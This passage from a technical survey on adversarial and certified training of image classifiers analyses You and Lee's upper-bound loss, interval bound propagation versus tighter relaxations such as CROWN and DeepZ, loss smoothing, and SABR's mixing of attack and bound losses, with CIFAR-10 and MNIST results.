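On the perturbed image, gradient descent on the attack loss raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong one equally fast. Descent on the bound raises the correct logit more than twice as fast but hardly lowers the wrong one. The correct logit's lead therefore grows only 24% faster under the bound, although the bound's gradient is 59% longer. The rest of the gradient raises both logits together, which does not change the predicted class. The quadratic term penalises such shared shifts even though they do not change the cross-entropy.

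Minimising the bound lowers the correct logit on the clean image faster than the wrong one, so the margin between them shrinks. This happens even though the formula includes the clean loss, which You and Lee describe as a term that improves clean accuracy. The gradient of that loss with respect to the clean logits cancels against part of the linear term's gradient, and the remainder always pulls the clean logits towards the perturbed ones. A real network cannot move the two sets of logits independently, because the same weights produce both, but this pull is a plausible reason for the loss of clean accuracy.

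The slack has a simple form. For cross-entropy, the last term in the exact Taylor equation equals the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed probabilities, the quantity that TRADES penalises. The bound can therefore be written as

$$\text{bound}=\text{attack loss}+\underbrace{\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)}_{\text{slack}}.$$

In the example, the slack is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. Like the TRADES penalty, it does not depend on which class is correct.

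The formula bounds the loss only at the perturbation that the attack found. If a stronger attack could move the logits to (−2, 1), the loss there would be 3.05, above the bound of 1.37. You and Lee's loss is never below the attack loss, but it may be above or below the worst-case loss. A low value therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss at other perturbations, and any gain in robustness has to be measured in tests.

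### Results on CIFAR-10

You and Lee trained a ResNet-18 with each method at ε = 8/255 and kept the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on validation images. The table gives accuracies in per cent when the bound replaces the attack loss throughout training. All the methods except PGD training use one-step attacks.

| Method | Distinguishing feature | Clean, attack loss | Clean, bound | AutoAttack, attack loss | AutoAttack, bound |
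|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | Starts from strong random noise | 81.21 | 80.76 | 45.17 | 47.00 |
| FGSM-CKPT | Varies the step size | 90.02 | 87.63 | 37.22 | 41.53 |
| FGSM-GA | Aligns gradients around each image | 82.93 | 79.75 | 45.75 | 47.33 |
| ELLE-A | Penalises a non-linear loss surface | 82.14 | 77.60 | 43.52 | 45.51 |
| Free-AT | Reuses gradients from weight updates | 75.99 | 72.98 | 41.38 | 42.82 |
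| FGSM-UAP | Starts from a few shared perturbations | 81.62 | 79.70 | 47.75 | 47.76 |
| FGSM-PGI | Starts from stored perturbations | 81.48 | 80.45 | 48.41 | 48.35 |
| FGSM-RS | Starts from a random point | 84.32 | 71.13 | 43.34 | 38.48 |
| PGD training | Takes ten steps | 81.53 | 80.24 | 48.33 | 49.91 |

Six of the nine methods gained between 1.4 and 4.3 points under AutoAttack, two did not change, and FGSM-RS lost almost 5. Clean accuracy fell for all nine methods, by between 0.45 points (N-FGSM) and 13 points (FGSM-RS). Free-AT and ELLE-A lost more than twice as much clean accuracy as they gained in robust accuracy.

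You and Lee report one figure per setting, without repeating random seeds or giving a measure of spread. The spread may be large, judging by a second comparison in their appendix with the same dataset, network and ε. There, plain N-FGSM scored 48.98% under AutoAttack instead of 45.17%, a difference about twice the gain from the bound in the table. The bound still helped, raising N-FGSM to 51.32%. The figures for PGD training barely differed between the two comparisons.

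The main evidence for a real gain is therefore that it appears in many settings. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, the bound raised AutoAttack accuracy for all nine methods, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. The tables for the other datasets are less tidy. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, N-FGSM and ELLE-A have identical values for all five accuracies with the new loss, which looks like a copying error.

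FGSM-RS, the random-start method that Wong and colleagues proposed, is prone to catastrophic overfitting. You and Lee suggest that the bound makes matters worse by smoothing the network around poor perturbations, and their conference slides list the case as a failure to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The timing of the collapse may explain much of the drop, because when a run collapses early, the best checkpoint comes from a network that has not finished training. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, trained FGSM-RS without any bound. Their best checkpoint had 73.81% clean accuracy and 37.07% under AutoAttack, close to You and Lee's figures with the bound, and their last checkpoint had 0.00% under AutoAttack.

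You and Lee's other runs fit this reading, since the bound raised the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS at ε = 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and also at 8/255 on the larger network. The fall at 8/255 on ResNet-18 is therefore poor evidence that the bound generally harms FGSM-RS, though it does show that the bound doesn't reliably prevent a collapse.

### Returning to the attack loss

You and Lee argue that the bound's larger gradients are useful early in training, when the network is still vulnerable, but later cause excessive regularisation. They therefore also tested a schedule that replaces the bound gradually with the attack loss. In epoch $t$ of $T$, the network minimises

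$$\Big(1-\frac tT\Big)\,\text{bound}+\frac tT\,\text{attack loss}\;=\;\text{attack loss}+\Big(1-\frac tT\Big)\,\text{slack}.$$

In the second form, the schedule reduces the weight of the hidden penalty from nearly 1 to 0. You and Lee trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 70 and 85, when the penalty's weight was 0.30 and 0.15 respectively. The final phase of training, when updates were small, therefore used a loss close to the ordinary attack loss.

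For PGD training on ResNet-18, the schedule gave 82.78% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than with the attack loss alone, but the robust gain is less than half that of the constant bound. ELLE-A benefited most from the schedule, keeping its full robust gain while its drop in clean accuracy shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. For N-FGSM, the schedule lowered robustness from 47.00% to 46.60% and recovered no clean accuracy.

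On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, You and Lee report results only for the schedule, because the constant bound reduced clean accuracy too much. With N-FGSM and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the schedule raised AutoAttack accuracy from 23.36% to 25.82% but still lowered clean accuracy from 55.40% to 51.99%.

### Does a flatter loss surface explain the gain?

You and Lee attribute the gain to a flatter loss surface around each image. They measured the loss's sharpest curvature on 1,000 test images, using the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the input. The average eigenvalue was generally smaller for networks trained with the bound. These networks also had fewer adversarial examples within the allowed set.

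There are good reasons to connect curvature with robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function with gradient $g$ and largest curvature ν. If the loss has to rise by $c$ before the answer changes, the smallest perturbation that changes it has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

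This is the exact distance when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With $\|g\|=1$ and $c=1$, a curvature of 4 gives a distance of 0.5, and the distance approaches 1 as the curvature falls to zero. The size of the gradient also matters, because a perfectly linear loss can still be steep.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness by penalising differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away, without training on attacked images. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 36.3% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Reducing curvature thus produced much, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training.

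Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised departures from linearity over the whole allowed set. Their measure is

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|,$$

and the loss at any allowed input is at most $\ell(x)+|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma$. Unlike You and Lee's formula, this one covers every allowed perturbation, provided that the maximum is exact. In practice, Qin and colleagues estimated it with a few steps of gradient ascent. They also showed that, for cross-entropy and under a quadratic approximation, a small γ limits the slope term too, unless the network gives the correct class a very low probability.

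The full penalty, which combines γ and the slope term, gave 52.81% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-40-8. Adversarial training gave 49.79%, and the paper's version of the curvature penalty gave 45.51%. On a smaller network, penalising γ alone gave 49.38%, and adding the slope term raised this to 51.13%. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the slope term raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%. Low curvature and low slope therefore both contribute to robustness, but an eigenvalue measures only curvature.

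Other work studies curvature separately from the choice of loss. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) found with a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

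These experiments make You and Lee's explanation plausible, but their eigenvalues are weak evidence for it, because halving all the logits changes the curvature of the loss without changing any prediction. In a two-class problem where the correct class's logit leads by 2 and the lead changes by one unit per unit of input, halving the logits reduces the curvature from 0.105 to 0.049. Shrinking the logits this way also lowers a penalty on squared logit changes, so training with that penalty encourages it. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) makes a similar point about an older penalty on logit changes, which also regularises the size of the logits. Smaller logits alone can't explain the gain under AutoAttack, but they could explain part of the fall in the eigenvalues.

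The results for FGSM-GA and ELLE-A also fit poorly with the flatness explanation. Both methods already penalise a non-linear loss surface, so further flattening should have helped them less. But they gained 1.6 and 2.0 points under AutoAttack, about as much as N-FGSM and PGD training.

### A stronger penalty on changes in the logits

The form of the slack suggests a simpler explanation, that the bound penalises changes in the logits, which most of these training methods had penalised too weakly or not at all. Such a penalty would raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, which is the usual pattern in You and Lee's results. It may also flatten the loss surface, in which case flatness would be a result of the penalty and possibly one of the ways it works.

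The FGSM-PGI loss already penalises the squared difference between the network's predictions at two perturbed versions of each image, one from the start of the attack and one from the end. When Jia and colleagues added this penalty to their best variant, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.99% to 49.00% and clean accuracy fell from 86.33% to 81.72%. If You and Lee's bound works mainly as a similar penalty, it should add little to FGSM-PGI. On ResNet-18 it added nothing, which offers some support for this explanation. TRADES, which penalises output changes in another way, reached 82.11% clean accuracy and 50.16% under AutoAttack in You and Lee's tests, slightly better than PGD training with the constant bound.

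*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. This penalty is the quadratic term of You and Lee's loss with an adjustable weight. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found that a network trained with it was not robust under the stated threat model and sometimes had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network.

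Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the penalty in several training set-ups on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. When half of each training batch was clean, logit pairing raised accuracy under their strongest PGD attack from 7.3% to 10.5%. When all the training images were attacked, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 6.4%, a difference of three images in 1,000. This counts against the penalty explanation, since You and Lee also trained on attacked images and saw gains. However, the perturbations were twice as large as in You and Lee's main experiments, and at 16/255 You and Lee's bound raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by only 0.7 points.

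Mosbach and colleagues also showed that penalties on logits can cause gradient masking. A handwritten-digit classifier trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, had 70.6% accuracy under a standard PGD attack but 5.0% under PGD with larger steps, more iterations and 10,000 random restarts. You and Lee's gains also appear under AutoAttack, so masking is a less likely explanation for them.

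### Compensation for weak attacks

You and Lee presented their loss as a way to improve robustness without using a stronger attack during training. A loss that lies above the attack loss might make up for what a one-step attack misses.

Qin and colleagues showed that a penalty can do this. Ordinary training on two-step PGD gave 0.0% accuracy under their strongest attack. When they instead used the two steps to estimate γ and penalised only that, accuracy was 44.50%. The same penalty gave just 1.60% with a single step, so it still needed an attack stronger than one step.

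The evidence that You and Lee's bound works in the same way is weaker. FGSM-CKPT had the lowest robust accuracy at the start and gained the most, as expected. But PGD training, which uses ten steps, gained as much as FGSM-GA and nearly as much as N-FGSM. One-step attacks also become less reliable as ε grows, so if the bound worked this way, it should help N-FGSM more at larger ε. Instead, N-FGSM's gain under AutoAttack shrank from 2.7 points at 4/255 to 2.3, 1.9 and 0.9 points at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The gain for PGD training shrank similarly, from 2.1 points to 0.7. You and Lee attribute this to the bound becoming looser as perturbations grow.

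The bound also misses the worst failures of one-step attacks. *SORA* describes a collapsed network, trained on FGSM at ε = 8/255, that still resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but not steps of 2/255. Its loss was high in a region between the clean image and the training perturbation. You and Lee's loss compares the logits at those two points and does not penalise what happens between them. FGSM-PGI's penalty instead compares two perturbed images. When Jia and colleagues added it to FGSM-RS, training did not collapse, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.80% at both the best and the last checkpoint.

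A stronger penalty on logit changes is therefore the explanation that best fits You and Lee's results, but they did not run the experiment that would settle the matter. That would require training networks on the attack loss plus an adjustable multiple of $\|\Delta\|_2^2$, with several random seeds, and comparing them at equal clean accuracy with networks trained on the bound. If the two did equally well, the KL term in the slack would be unnecessary, and the proof's weight of 1/4 would be just one setting among many.

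## Choosing a relaxation that gradient descent can train

You and Lee's formula bounds the loss at one perturbation. To bound it at every allowed perturbation, a designer needs a relaxation, a simpler set that contains all the values a network layer can take. IBP is the loosest of the common relaxations, yet training with it has often produced the most robust networks. Experiments suggest that the losses from tighter relaxations are hard for gradient descent to minimise, and that looseness is no advantage in itself.

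### Interval bound propagation layer by layer

IBP starts at the input, where each pixel ranges from a lower limit $l$, ε below its value, to an upper limit $u$, ε above it. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the calculation is simplest with the centre $\mu=(l+u)/2$ and the radius $r=(u-l)/2$ of each interval. In the notation of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the next layer has

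$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A negative weight reverses an interval but leaves it as wide as a positive weight of the same size would. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both limits.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) analyses a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, a ReLU is applied to each, and the output is their sum. IBP gives each first-layer neuron a centre of 0 and a radius of 1 + 1 = 2, so its bounds are −2 and 2. After the ReLU the bounds are 0 and 2, which gives output bounds of 0 and 4. The true maximum of the output is 2, because the first neuron reaches 2 only when $x_2=1$ and the second only when $x_2=-1$.

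The slack arises because IBP tracks the range of each neuron but not how neurons depend on one another. For example, suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, one layer copies it into two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as unrelated and adds their radii, which gives a range of −2 to 2. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calls this the wrapping effect and shows that it makes IBP's bounds far from optimal even in networks with linear activations. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that solving an optimisation problem for each neuron can take the dependencies into account, but this takes far more computation than a few multiplications.

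### Tighter ways to treat a ReLU

The tighter relaxations describe each neuron by linear formulas in the neurons of the previous layer. To find a neuron's limits, they substitute these formulas backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. In the example above, this gives $x-x=0$ exactly. A ReLU adds no slack if the sign of its input is certain. The relaxations differ in how they enclose an unstable ReLU, one whose input can have either sign.

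- **hBox** uses the same constants as IBP for an unstable ReLU, 0 and $u$, and treats everything else exactly.
- **DeepZ** encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope $\lambda=u/(u-l)$.
- **CROWN** has the same upper line as DeepZ. Its lower line is 0 if the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and $x$ otherwise, which keeps the enclosed area small.
- **CROWN-IBP** computes the limits of all hidden neurons with IBP and uses CROWN only for the final output. Its cost grows linearly with the network's depth, whereas CROWN's grows quadratically.

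In the example network, both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so λ is 1/2. The relaxations give the following ranges for the sum, whose true range is 0 to 2:

| Relaxation | Lower line | Upper line | Range of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP and hBox | $0$ | $u$ | 0 to 4 |
| DeepZ | $\lambda x$ | $\lambda(x-l)$ | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN and CROWN-IBP | $0$ or $x$ | $\lambda(x-l)$ | 0 to 3 |

DeepZ gives a tighter upper bound than IBP but a looser lower bound, which is negative even though a sum of ReLUs can't be. Of the relaxations here, only hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. The others are tighter on most ordinary networks, but researchers have to show this by measurement.

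### The paradox

Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. They recorded the percentage of test images that each relaxation could certify as ε rose from 0 to 0.07, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and took the area under this curve, for which a perfect score is 7. They then trained new networks on each relaxation's upper bound and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and at 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

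| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion-MNIST, dense | Fashion-MNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
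| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

On the convolutional MNIST network, training with IBP certified 86.8% of images and training with CROWN only 70.2%, although CROWN had a much better tightness score. IBP certified the most images on every network except the dense Fashion-MNIST one, where CROWN-IBP was 0.7 points ahead. That lead means little, since IBP's results on this network ranged from 38.8% to 45.0% over ten random seeds, with a mean of 41.5%.

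The same check weakens one of IBP's wins. On the dense MNIST network, the 74.0% in the table was the best of ten seeds, and the mean was 70.7%, almost the same as CROWN-IBP's single run. IBP's lead on the convolutional MNIST network is much more secure. Its mean was 86.1%, and it beat CROWN by at least 15 points in all eleven variations that Jovanović and colleagues tried, including different starting weights, learning rates and amounts of data.

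The paradox also depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5% on the dense MNIST network, against 89.5% for IBP, and the two were nearly equal on the convolutional network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found a similar pattern on larger networks after tuning every method equally and certifying with a complete verifier. CROWN-IBP beat IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) and on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255 (22.14% against 19.82%), but did worse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

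Training also changes which relaxation is tighter. On the convolutional MNIST network trained with IBP, DeepZ and CROWN each certified at most 46.7% of images at ε = 0.3, while IBP certified 86.8%. On the network trained with CROWN, IBP certified none. A tightness score measured on an ordinary network therefore applies at the start of training and may not hold at the end.

### What a perfect optimiser would achieve

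Jovanović and colleagues proved that a strictly tighter relaxation cannot have a lower best result. Let $\mathrm{CR}(\theta,r)$ be the share of images that relaxation $r$ certifies on the network with weights θ. Suppose $r_1$ is strictly tighter than $r_2$, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the best weights for each. Then

$$\mathrm{CR}(\theta_2,r_2)\ \le\ \mathrm{CR}(\theta_2,r_1)\ \le\ \mathrm{CR}(\theta_1,r_1).$$

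The first step holds because the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one does on the same network. The second holds because $\theta_1$ is the best choice for $r_1$. With a perfect optimiser, hBox would therefore do at least as well as IBP, but in the experiments it did worse in all six columns.

The theorem applies only to pairs such as hBox and IBP, where one relaxation is tighter than the other on every network. It also assumes that the optimiser maximises certified accuracy, whereas training minimises a bound on the cross-entropy. The earlier example with models A and B showed that perfectly minimising a tight bound can still produce the worse model. hBox's deficit could therefore come from gradient descent getting stuck or from a loss whose minimum is at a worse model. Jovanović and colleagues investigated the first possibility and found that discontinuity and sensitivity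 make a loss hard to minimise by gradient descent.

### Jumps in the bound

A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights always makes only a tiny change in the bound. CROWN is not, because its lower line switches between 0 and $x$. A network with a single adjustable parameter $w$ is enough to show the effect. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1.$$

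For $w$ between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input ranges from $w-1$ to $w+1$, and the true minimum of $y$ is always 1. If $w\le 0$, the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, so CROWN uses the lower line 0 and gives the exact bound, 1. If $w>0$, CROWN uses the line $x+w$, which has minimum $w-1$, so the bound is $(w-1)+1=w$. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ increases past zero.

| $w$ | True minimum | IBP | DeepZ | CROWN |
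|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| just above 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $y$ is the lead of the correct class, certified training tries to raise such a lower bound. At $w=0.1$, CROWN's bound is 0.1 and its gradient points towards larger $w$, although reducing $w$ by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1. At $w=-0.01$ the gradient is zero, so it gives no sign that a small increase in $w$ would lower the bound by a whole unit. IBP happens to be exact here.

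hBox has jumps of a different kind. Suppose the same network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$ twice and subtracts one copy from the other. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox treats the copies as unrelated, and its lower bound falls towards −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w=1$ both ReLUs become certain to be active, the copies cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP's bound stays at −2 from there on, which is looser but has no jump.

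CROWN-IBP's bounds can jump as the weights change, as CROWN's do, while those of IBP and DeepZ are continuous for all weights. DeepZ's two lines converge to the exact ReLU as it becomes stable, because their slope λ approaches 1 as $l$ rises to 0 and approaches 0 as $u$ falls to 0.

### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ is continuous, but training with it still produced poor networks. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and examine how the output bound depends on δ. The dependence is piecewise linear for IBP and hBox, but more complicated for DeepZ and CROWN, because the slope $u/(u-l)$ has weights in both its numerator and its denominator, and later layers multiply and add many such fractions.

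The result is a ratio of two polynomials, whose degree can reach $2\cdot 3^{H-1}M^{H}$ in a network with $H$ hidden layers of $M$ neurons. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000, compared with 20,100 for CROWN-IBP, which takes $u$ and $l$ from IBP. High-degree functions like these can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck. In the one-parameter network, DeepZ's bound is $(1+w^2)/2$, which curves even though the true minimum is flat.

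The degrees are worst-case limits and don't measure how uneven the loss is in a real network. Jovanović and colleagues plotted two small networks in which gradient descent stalled on a CROWN or DeepZ bound and ended below the value it reached with IBP, but they chose these from many random networks as the clearest illustrations. The two properties also don't rank the relaxations precisely. CROWN has both faults and DeepZ only one, yet they did about equally well on the convolutional MNIST network.

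It is difficult to fix one property without damaging another. For example, if CROWN always uses the lower line $x$ for an unstable ReLU, the switch at the midpoint disappears, but a new jump appears where the ReLU becomes certain to be inactive. Extending the line $x$ to inactive ReLUs removes that jump too, but makes the relaxation much looser. Jovanović and colleagues tested a family of such modifications on MNIST, and none outperformed IBP.

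### Adding looseness on purpose

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether looseness explains IBP's success by training networks with an even looser version. Their LooseIBP replaces each interval $[l,u]$ before a ReLU with $[l-\omega,\,u+\omega]$. The bound stays continuous and piecewise linear, so only its tightness gets worse. They trained the convolutional MNIST network with four random seeds for each ω.

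| Widening ω | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (%) | 85.4 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |

Certified accuracy fell at every step, from 85.4% to 13.4%, barely above the 11.3% reached by runs that failed completely. The test may explain part of the fall, because it certifies each network with the relaxation used to train it, and a looser relaxation certifies fewer images on any network. But the results show no sign that a looser relaxation helped at any ω.

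A second version of LooseIBP gives cleaner evidence about jumps. Its widening follows a sawtooth pattern between 0 and ω, with $F$ jumps for each unit a limit moves. It is strictly tighter than the first version, so it certifies at least as many images on any given network. With ω = 1 and $F=1$, it reached 81.8% certified accuracy, slightly more than the 80.0% of the continuous version. With $F=1000$, certified accuracy fell to 57.0%, though it varied widely between seeds. The average widening was about the same for both values of $F$, so the additional jumps must have harmed training.

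IBP does well despite its loose bound, because the bound changes gradually and simply with the weights. These results rule out looseness itself as the reason for IBP's success.

### Smoothing the loss over the weights

If jumps and sensitivity are what hold back tight relaxations, removing them should reverse the ranking. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights:

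$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2 I)}\,L(\theta').$$

The noise affects only the weights, and the bound still covers every allowed change to the image. Balauca and colleagues proved that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable unless the original loss grows extremely fast, and that smoothing makes local minima shallower. In the one-parameter network with σ = 0.1, CROWN's bound now declines steadily from 0.98 at $w=-0.2$ to 0.54 at 0 and 0.22 at 0.2, instead of dropping at a single point, so gradient descent can move toward the better values. The amount of smoothing matters because a very small σ leaves the jumps almost intact and a large one flattens the useful minima too.

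Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. The first, PGPE, measures the loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights and estimates the gradient from the differences in loss. They trained a small network with about 5,000 to 7,000 weights and certified it with a complete verifier, so that no relaxation gained an advantage from being used in both training and certification. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The paper calls CROWN by its other name, DeepPoly.

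| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Switching from ordinary gradients to PGPE changed the best-performing method from IBP to CROWN in all four settings, as the explanation predicts. The gain was largest on an even smaller MNIST network, where CROWN's certified accuracy rose from 68.47% to 85.00%, compared with 82.46% for IBP with ordinary gradients.

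The reversal happened partly because IBP got worse. Its loss was already smooth, and PGPE estimated the gradient crudely, using only 128 directions for thousands of weights. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, while the ordinary runs started from random weights scaled to suit IBP, so smoothing was not the only difference. At the two larger values of ε, IBP with ordinary gradients still gave the best result overall.

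The second approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly shifted copies of the weights, and two copies were enough. On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, RGS raised CROWN from 90.04% to 91.88% and CROWN-IBP from 88.76% to 90.71%, while IBP fell from 91.23% to 90.46%. The drop in IBP suggests that the gains don't come from a general benefit of noisy weights, which should have helped IBP too.

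However, RGS cannot fully remove the effect of jumps. In the one-parameter network, CROWN's gradient is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so averaging these gradients cannot capture the drop at the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous. The gains from RGS therefore support the general claim that tight relaxations are hard to optimise, but they are weaker evidence on whether jumps or sensitivity are the cause.

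On a five-layer network with 281,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN with RGS certified 54.91% of images and IBP certified 45.36%. CROWN without smoothing reached 53.16%, so most of the lead over IBP came from tightness. The paradox did not appear here, perhaps because IBP's bounds can loosen exponentially with depth and tightness matters more in deeper networks. On a wider version of this network, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34%, more than the 55.99% that Mao and colleagues got from IBP on a network with almost fourteen times as many weights.

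### The cost of tight bounds, and the limit at large perturbations

Smoothing with PGPE took more than a week on eight GPUs for some experiments. RGS is up to 40 times faster and only doubles the compute needed to train with CROWN, but CROWN itself needs a lot of compute. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN with RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per pass through the data, or about 350 GPU-hours for the full 160 passes. IBP took one hour on a single GPU of the same type. Balauca and colleagues did not have enough compute to train CROWN on the seven-layer network that most current work on certified training uses.

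At large ε, smoothing was not enough for CROWN to outperform IBP, even where the computation was feasible. On the five-layer network at ε = 8/255, CROWN with RGS certified 25.25% of CIFAR-10 images and IBP certified 29.12%. When Balauca and colleagues continued training the IBP-trained weights with CROWN and RGS, certified accuracy rose only to 29.25%. They suggest that large perturbations leave many more ReLUs unstable, which makes certification much harder, and that a network then needs the strong regularisation that IBP provides. They also say that jumps, lack of smoothness and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox.

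Measurements by Mao and colleagues fit this view. They divided the best possible width of the output interval, computed on a locally linear version of the network, by the width of IBP's interval. A ratio near 1 means that training has constrained the weights enough to make IBP almost exact. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy consistently had the lowest ratios, so IBP's penalty was harmful. At large ε, all the networks had much higher ratios, and the least constrained ones were not necessarily the best. The LooseIBP experiment is consistent with this, because IBP's existing looseness may favour easily certified weights even though widening the intervals further does not help.

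*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still attributes IBP's success in training to smoothness and continuity, but notes that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more. A designer with enough computing time should therefore try CROWN with smoothing if the perturbations are small and the network is modest in size. IBP is the better starting point for large perturbations or larger networks, usually mixed with an attack loss to reduce its excessive penalty.

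## Setting the loss between an attack and an upper bound

When a training loss mixes an attack loss with an IBP upper bound, most current methods set the weight of each with one number between 0 and 1, the over-approximation coefficient α. At α = 0 the network trains on the attack loss alone, and at α = 1 it trains on the upper bound alone. Changing only the perturbation size can move the best α from 0.004 to 0.5. In certified training, the choice of α usually matters more than the formula that mixes the two losses.

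### Four formulas

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a family of losses *expressive* if it meets three conditions. The loss always lies between the attack loss and the upper bound, it rises continuously with α, and it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the upper bound at α = 1. Many formulas satisfy this definition because it doesn't specify how the loss rises between these two endpoints.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the set of inputs that the bound covers. It first runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box of radius αε that contains the attacked image. If a box centred on the attacked image would extend beyond the allowed set, SABR moves it inwards:

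$$\mathcal L^{\text{SABR}}_\alpha=\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}\big(\{x':\|x'-x_\alpha\|_\infty\le\alpha\epsilon\}\big),$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the allowed point closest to the attacked image that leaves room for the box. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, ε is 8 steps and the attack raises the pixel to 108. With α = 0.25 the box has a radius of 2, so it covers values from 104 to 108.

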